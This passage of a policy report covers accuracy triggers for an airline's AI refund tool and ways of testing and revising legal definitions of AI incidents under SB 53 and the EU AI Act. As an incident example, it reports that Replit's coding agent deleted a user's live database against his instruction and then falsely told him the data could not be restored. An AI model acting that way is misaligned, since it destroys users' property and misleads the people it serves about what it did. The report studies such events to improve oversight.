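A larger sample reduces both kinds of error. Checking 1,600 decisions a month would halve the standard error, so the parties could raise the threshold to about 93.9% and keep the rate of false triggers similar. If each check costs $5, the monthly bill would rise from $2,000 to $8,000. That could be worthwhile for a tool whose mistakes are expensive, but it is a lot to spend when the remedy is $50,000.

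The auditor's mistakes can also set off the trigger. Suppose the auditor misjudges 2% of cases, whether the tool was right or wrong. A tool that is 95% accurate would then appear to be 93.2% accurate, and the 92.8% trigger would fire in about 39% of good months instead of 3%. A second person should therefore recheck every case that the first marks as an error. This adds about 27 checks in a typical month, which is much less work than auditing a larger sample, and it removes most of the problem.

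### What the average leaves out

Average accuracy, even when measured perfectly, may not reflect the harm the airline cares about, so basis risk remains after the parties have set the threshold well.

Suppose 10% of refund requests are in Spanish. After an update, the tool's accuracy rises to 97% for other requests and drops to 77% for Spanish ones. Overall accuracy is still 95%, so the trigger is no more likely to fire than before, yet wrong decisions for Spanish-speaking customers have risen from about 100 a month to 460.

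A single expensive mistake can also fail to set off the trigger. Suppose the tool refunds a company $300,000 for a charter flight that the company never paid for. The auditor checks 2% of decisions, so there is a 98% chance that this one isn't checked. If it is checked, it counts as one error in 400, the same as a mistake over a $20 baggage fee.

**Subgroup triggers.** The parties can set a separate threshold for Spanish requests. Such triggers may be insurable, since Armilla's *AI Insurance* lists both bias and accuracy among the measures a warranty can use. But an ordinary month's audit contains only about 40 Spanish cases, too few to detect smaller declines reliably. A trigger at five or more errors would catch the fall to 77% about 97% of the time but a fall to 90% only 37% of the time, and it would fire in about 5% of good months.

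Auditing 400 Spanish cases would make this trigger as reliable as the main one, but it would nearly double the cost of the audit. The auditor would also have to weight the results so that the extra Spanish cases didn't distort the overall average. More groups create more false triggers. With five groups of 40 cases each, at least one trigger would fire in about 22% of good months. The parties should choose a few groups in advance, based on where a failure is likely or would do the most harm.

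The airline can require a person to approve any refund above $10,000, which caps the loss the tool can cause alone in a single refund. If 1% of requests exceed that amount and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews will take 50 hours of staff time a month. Human review fails if staff approve whatever the tool recommends, so the airline should occasionally include a request it knows is wrong and check whether they notice.

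The supplier can agree to an **indemnity top-up**, which pays for proven losses above $10,000 from any single error, up to a limit such as $1 million. Maier and Scherer recommend using a parametric policy to complement indemnity insurance, rather than as the only protection, when losses are "heavy-tailed", meaning that rare cases can be extremely large.

The top-up has to apply even in months when the accuracy trigger doesn't fire, or it would pay nothing for the charter refund. To claim it, the airline must prove the loss, show that the tool caused it and explain why nobody stopped the payment. The supplier will need more insurance, and the claim could take months. Limiting the top-up to losses above $10,000 reserves that work for the few cases that justify the expense, while ordinary bad months still lead to a quick fixed payment.

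## Testing and revising a definition

The drafter of a reporting law has to test words such as "serious harm" or "loss of control" on real events, because nobody can calculate how often they will give the wrong result, the way an airline and its supplier can for an accuracy trigger. Sidhu and colleagues list validating definitions among the field's open problems, and there is no standard method for it in AI. The procedure below is adapted from how insurers compare past payouts with past losses.

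### A back-test in six steps

1. Collect past events, near misses and harmless events. A test that includes only disasters can't reveal false triggers. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a searchable view of the AI Incident Database (AIID) with filters for type of risk and severity, which is a quick way to find candidates. Public records leave out whatever the press missed, so the drafter should add cases from company logs and complaints, and some invented ones.

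2. Set aside about a third of the events for the last step.

3. Ask a panel to rate how serious each event was, without showing them the draft. People who have read the wording may start to treat whatever it covers as serious. A concrete question works best, such as "Should the regulator have heard about this within two weeks?" Members should answer alone before they discuss the events, and the drafter should keep both sets of answers.

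4. Have two other people apply the draft to each event and answer yes, no or unclear. They should see only the facts that the company had when its report would have been due, because a definition that works only with hindsight is no use to a company facing a deadline.

5. Count the missed events and false triggers, and weigh them by cost.

6. Revise the wording and test it on the events set aside earlier. Wording that a drafter has adjusted to fit familiar cases often does worse on new ones.

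For each missed event, the drafter should also note which condition it failed. If 15 of 20 missed events failed only because nobody was injured, the drafter should reconsider the injury condition. Mengesha and colleagues use a similar check on research questions. If many records match some parts of a question but few match all of it, the question may be too specific.

### Four definitions and five events

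A small version of step 4 shows where existing definitions are hard to apply. Two of the five events are already familiar: the Hugging Face break-in, and the death of Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT. The other three are:

- **Replit.** In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could.
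- **Workday.** In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that it discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025, a judge let the age claims proceed as a collective action, without deciding whether the software was biased.
- **Voting information.** After President Biden left the 2024 election race, the chatbot Grok told users, wrongly, that it was too late to change the names on the ballot in nine states. Five states' top election officials complained, and Grok began directing people to an official voting website.

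The table ignores borders and starting dates, and covers only whether each event fits the wording:

| Event | OECD (AI incident) | AIID (incident) | SB 53 (critical safety incident) | EU (serious incident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face break-in** | Yes | Yes | Unclear: did it demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk? | Unclear, but probably yes: was the harm serious, and does the testing exemption apply? |
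| **Death after chatbot conversations** | Unclear: did the chatbot contribute? | Yes, as an allegation | Probably no: the model answered a user, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had lost control of it | Unclear: did the chatbot contribute? |
| **Replit** | Yes | Yes | No | Probably no: he recovered the data |
| **Workday** | Unclear: was the software biased? | Yes, as an allegation | No | Unclear: was it biased, and on a large scale? |
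| **Voting information** | Unclear: a hazard, unless it harmed somebody | Unclear: did anyone rely on it? | No | Unclear: which obligation under EU law did it breach? |

The AIID's definition covers four of the five events because it accepts allegations. SB 53 clearly covers none, which is not a fault in itself because legislators never meant the law to cover hiring software. Only the break-in therefore tests whether SB 53 covers what they intended.

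Some cells are unclear because facts are missing. An investigator or a court might eventually establish whether ChatGPT contributed to a death or whether Workday's software was biased. Better wording can't supply those facts, but a drafter can require a first report based on an allegation. A drafter can fix other cells with better wording. These would stay unclear even if every log were public, because lawyers could still argue about what "materially increased" means.

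The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) helps with some of the EU cells, although it covers only high-risk systems. Under the draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have happened in the same form without it. It excludes incidents that result from unexpected use. OpenAI has argued that Raine broke its terms of use, but a teenager breaking them is hardly unexpected.

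The draft is less helpful for the Replit case. To qualify, property damage should make the property unusable for its purpose and cost more than 5% of the purchase price, but a database that a company built itself has no purchase price. Changing a fact can show what the draft would cover. If an agent had destroyed a hospital's patient records and nobody could restore them, the draft would treat the loss as irreversible, and the event would probably qualify if it seriously disrupted the hospital.

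Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information, but SB 53's deception provision covers only deception of the model's developer. A drafter who wants to cover agents that mislead their users would need to add that to the definition.

The AIID's editors would look for evidence that somebody relied on the wrong voting information. Atherton and McGregor say that a false answer nobody relied on is usually an issue or a product error. The officials' complaint shows that the answers caused them some work, but not that anyone failed to vote.

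Before the EU's postponed rules for hiring tools take effect, the Commission could try its "large scale" test on known cases of alleged bias.

### Comparing two rules by cost

Suppose a regulator collects 1,000 events that AI companies' monitoring software flagged in one year, and a panel rates 40 of them as serious. An injury rule would require a report when someone is injured, and a limits rule would require one when an AI system acts outside its authorised limits.

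| | Injury rule (A) | Limits rule (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | 8 | 120 |
| **Serious events caught** | 8 | 32 |
| **Missed events** | 32 | 8 |
| **False triggers** | 0 | 88 |

The injury rule produces no false triggers, but it misses 80% of the serious events. The limits rule reduces that to 20%, but nearly three-quarters of its reports are false triggers.

To choose between them, the regulator needs a price for a missed event. The limits rule costs 112 more reviews and catches 24 more serious events:

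112 / 24 ≈ 4.7 reviews for each extra serious event.

So the limits rule is better if a missed incident costs more than about 4.7 reviews, or about $9,300 if each review takes $2,000 of staff time.

The cost of missing an event is the later harm that a report could have prevented, since a report can't undo the harm already done. If one report in ten lets officials prevent a similar event that would have cost $200,000, catching a serious event is worth $20,000 on average, and the limits rule is preferable. Reviewing all 1,000 events would also catch the last eight, but at 110 extra reviews for each, or $220,000, which is too much for catches worth $20,000 each.

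Suppose two of the 40 events were each 100 times as bad as any of the others, and in both, medical software injured many patients while working within its limits. Only the injury rule catches these two. If each of the other events counts as one unit of harm, the injury rule misses 32 units and the limits rule misses 206. The injury rule also needs fewer reviews, so it is better however missed harm is weighed against the work of reviewing.

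A definition could instead accept either condition. If the other six injuries also involved an AI system exceeding its limits, the combined rule would produce 122 reports and miss only six ordinary events. Compared with the injury rule alone, it would require about 4.4 more reviews for each extra event it caught. The drafter would not have found this option by looking only at the two miss rates.

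Suppose most of the panel called each of the 40 events serious, but the members were unanimous about only 24. The injury rule covers 8 of those 24, and the limits rule covers 18. The limits rule also covers 12 of another 20 events that only a minority considered serious.

| Events that count as serious | Extra events the limits rule catches | Extra reviews for each |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 on which everyone agreed | 10 | 11.2 |
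| The 40 with a majority | 24 | 4.7 |
| All 60 that anyone called serious | 36 | 3.1 |

If one missed incident is considered as bad as 20 reviews, the limits rule is the best choice in every row and the panel needs no further debate. If a miss is considered only as bad as five reviews, the best choice depends on who is right about the disputed events, so the panel should discuss those events before anyone changes the wording.

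Panel members may also disagree about how bad a miss is. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a quantity when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A drafter can tolerate more disagreement than that, because the drafter only needs to know whether a miss's estimated severity is above the break-even. Estimates from 20 to 5,000 reviews differ by a factor of 250, but the limits rule is the better choice at every estimate in that range.

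Forty serious events is also a small sample. If the limits rule misses eight of them, its long-run miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%. A second rule that missed seven wouldn't be noticeably better.

### When the company holds the evidence

Both rules depend on the 1,000 events that somebody flagged. If another 60 serious events never entered the logs, the limits rule really missed 68 out of 100. Companies have several ways to keep an event from becoming a report, some of which need no dishonesty:

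| What the company does | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't look** | It never logs which files its coding agent deletes | Customers' complaints, or an audit of the logging |
| **Relabels the event** | It records a deletion as a "user configuration error" | An outsider who rereads a sample of closed cases |
| **Splits the event** | It treats one fault that affected 40 customers as 40 minor cases | A search for cases with the same cause |
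| **Disputes when it knew** | It says it "discovered" the fault when its lawyers finished their review, three weeks after an engineer described it | Dated messages from staff and customers |

SB 53 leaves room for the last two. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that catastrophic risk must arise from a "single incident". A model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times without meeting that condition. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), starts the 15-day clock when a developer discovers an incident but doesn't define discovery. Before Cruise's staff met regulators, they knew that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, so it can matter a great deal whose knowledge counts as discovery.

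A drafter can settle this by stating that a company knows about an event once any employee or contractor who handles safety, security or complaints has credible information about it. Under the European Commission's draft, a business that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system should tell the provider within 24 hours. That message gives an outsider a date on which the provider had the information. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the business.

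The draft also gives examples of changes that a provider must announce to the authorities in advance, including disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. This protects existing evidence but doesn't help if the provider never collected the data.

### How much goes unreported in older systems

Reporting can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

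Consumer products are very different. In an EU poll that Wei and Heim cite, people who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. This suggests that a regulator relying on reports from the public would miss much of what retailers know. Many of the problems were probably trivial, though, so the poll doesn't measure how much serious harm goes unreported.

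Such figures are easy to misread. Medical device manufacturers account for 90% of the reports in MedWatch, but they could still be leaving out most failures, because the 90% is a share of the reports received.

A regulator can estimate how many events went unreported by comparing two sources. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a company reports 60 serious events and users report 40 through a separate channel, with 24 events appearing in both sets. The company reported 24 of the users' 40 events, or 60%. If it reported other events at the same rate, there were about 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. The two sources together contain 76 events, so about 24 appear in neither.

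This works only if the two sources are independent. A dramatic event is more likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. The regulator should treat 100 as a rough minimum and do the calculation separately for different kinds of harm.

### Finding the missing reports

Hennis notes that the EU's Code of Practice lists public forums, social media and software repositories among the places a developer may monitor for signs of how people use its model. Such monitoring could have found the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki. Regulators and researchers can also search these places without the developer's help. But a search of public websites won't reveal a deleted private database or a biased hiring decision.

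**Reports from users.** People usually complain to the company they deal with directly, so an AI law could require that company to pass credible complaints to the model's developer and, for serious harm, to the regulator. China already requires AI service providers to let users report problems. Wei and Heim describe a US Coast Guard centre that accepts reports of many kinds of incidents and sends each to the right agency. A similar centre would suit AI, because a person harmed by a chatbot may not know who made the model or which agency is responsible.

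**Reports from staff.** Employees can reveal relabelling that no customer would notice. LawAI explains that SB 53 protects any employee who reasonably believes that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident and tells the authorities. Employees who report a catastrophic risk that doesn't break the law are protected only if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, but the employee can also sue for damages.

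These protections also depend on the definition. An engineer who saw agents break into another company would have to judge whether the break-in was a critical safety incident before knowing whether the law required a report. A safer rule would protect anyone who reports a dangerous event in good faith, even if the event turns out to fall below the threshold.

**Audits.** An auditor can check events that a company flagged but didn't report. Under the limits rule, there are 880 of these. If the auditor picks 300 at random and finds none that met the rule, the share that did is probably below 1%, or fewer than nine events. A panel can use the same sample to test the definition by checking whether the rule left out anything serious. This audit can't find events the company never flagged, so the auditor should also stage a few harmless breaches and check whether the monitoring software detects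 them.

An AI law could reduce the penalty for a company that reports early and corrects its report later, as aviation rules do for pilots. SB 53 allows amended reports but doesn't provide for a lower penalty. The reduction should apply to penalties for mistakes in the report and delays in understanding what happened, but not to penalties for the harm itself.

A regulator with a small budget should start with reporting channels for users and staff, which cost relatively little and can reveal events that the company didn't log or chose not to report. Audits cost more, but they are the only one of these remedies that produces an error rate. Protecting companies that report promptly does little on its own, because a company that expects nobody to find out doesn't need the protection.

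### The power to call in an event

Even a tested definition will miss something new, so a legislature can let the regulator demand a report on an event below the threshold. Uuk reports that the European Commission has used its general power to request information in this way with OpenAI and Anthropic. With a similar power, California could have demanded a full account of the Hugging Face break-in without first deciding whether it was a critical safety incident.

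Under the limits rule, companies can plan for 120 reports a year. If the regulator can call in any of the other 880 events, reporting becomes less predictable, because companies have to keep evidence on all 1,000 and can't tell which ones will matter. Cautious companies will also report doubtful events in advance. If they reported a quarter of the 880, the total would rise to 340, and the regulator would lose much of the benefit of having a threshold.

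Officials may also use their discretion unfairly, asking for reports of events at unpopular companies and overlooking the same events elsewhere. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that could damage their own reputation.

The power is still worth having in a reporting law if it has limits. The regulator should give written reasons, act within a fixed period such as 12 months, and ask only for information. A company shouldn't face a penalty for failing to report an event that the definition didn't cover. If officials use the power on the same kind of event three times in a year, they should propose adding it to the definition, so that companies can know the rule in advance.

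A contract that pays out money shouldn't let one side decide afterwards that an event counts, because the other side will charge for the uncertainty and the payment will no longer be quick or automatic. Malawi's drought insurer first refused to pay, then corrected its model and paid. The money helped the country but came too late for its plans.

### Scheduled reviews

Each year, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of who must report, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must consider how simple each definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what must be reported. Those two criteria would be good tests for that definition too, and legislators could add it to the review with a one-line amendment.

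The Commission's draft sets no fixed date for reviewing the EU's definition of a serious incident. It says only that the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, "may" evaluate incident reporting. A fixed date is better, because officials busy with new incidents can always postpone an optional review.

Some events should prompt a review sooner. The AIID's editors rethought their categories after submissions that didn't fit had piled up, and a regulator could likewise count the reports it rejects. A serious event that the definition didn't cover is an even clearer reason for a review, as is a change in the technology, such as agents becoming able to make payments on their own.

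Each revision makes it harder to compare years. If a regulator replaced the injury rule with the limits rule, reports would rise from 8 to 120 even if AI had become no more dangerous. Atherton and McGregor apply the AIID's current guide to new records by default and treat correcting old ones as a separate project, with a defined scope and a record of every change. A regulator can also apply both definitions to the same year's events to show how much of a rise comes from the change in definition.

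A revision clause for a reporting law might read:

> The agency will test this definition every year against a sample of reported and unreported events, and within 90 days of any serious event that the definition missed. It will publish the number of missed events and false triggers. Before changing the definition, it will apply the old and new wording to the same events and publish both results. A change applies only to events that begin at least 60 days after the agency publishes it.

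The 60 days give companies time to change their monitoring. In an emergency, the agency could use its call-in power while they do so. A contract needs a stricter version, in which both sides must agree to any change, because a company that could change the trigger on its own would be tempted to do so after a month with many incidents.
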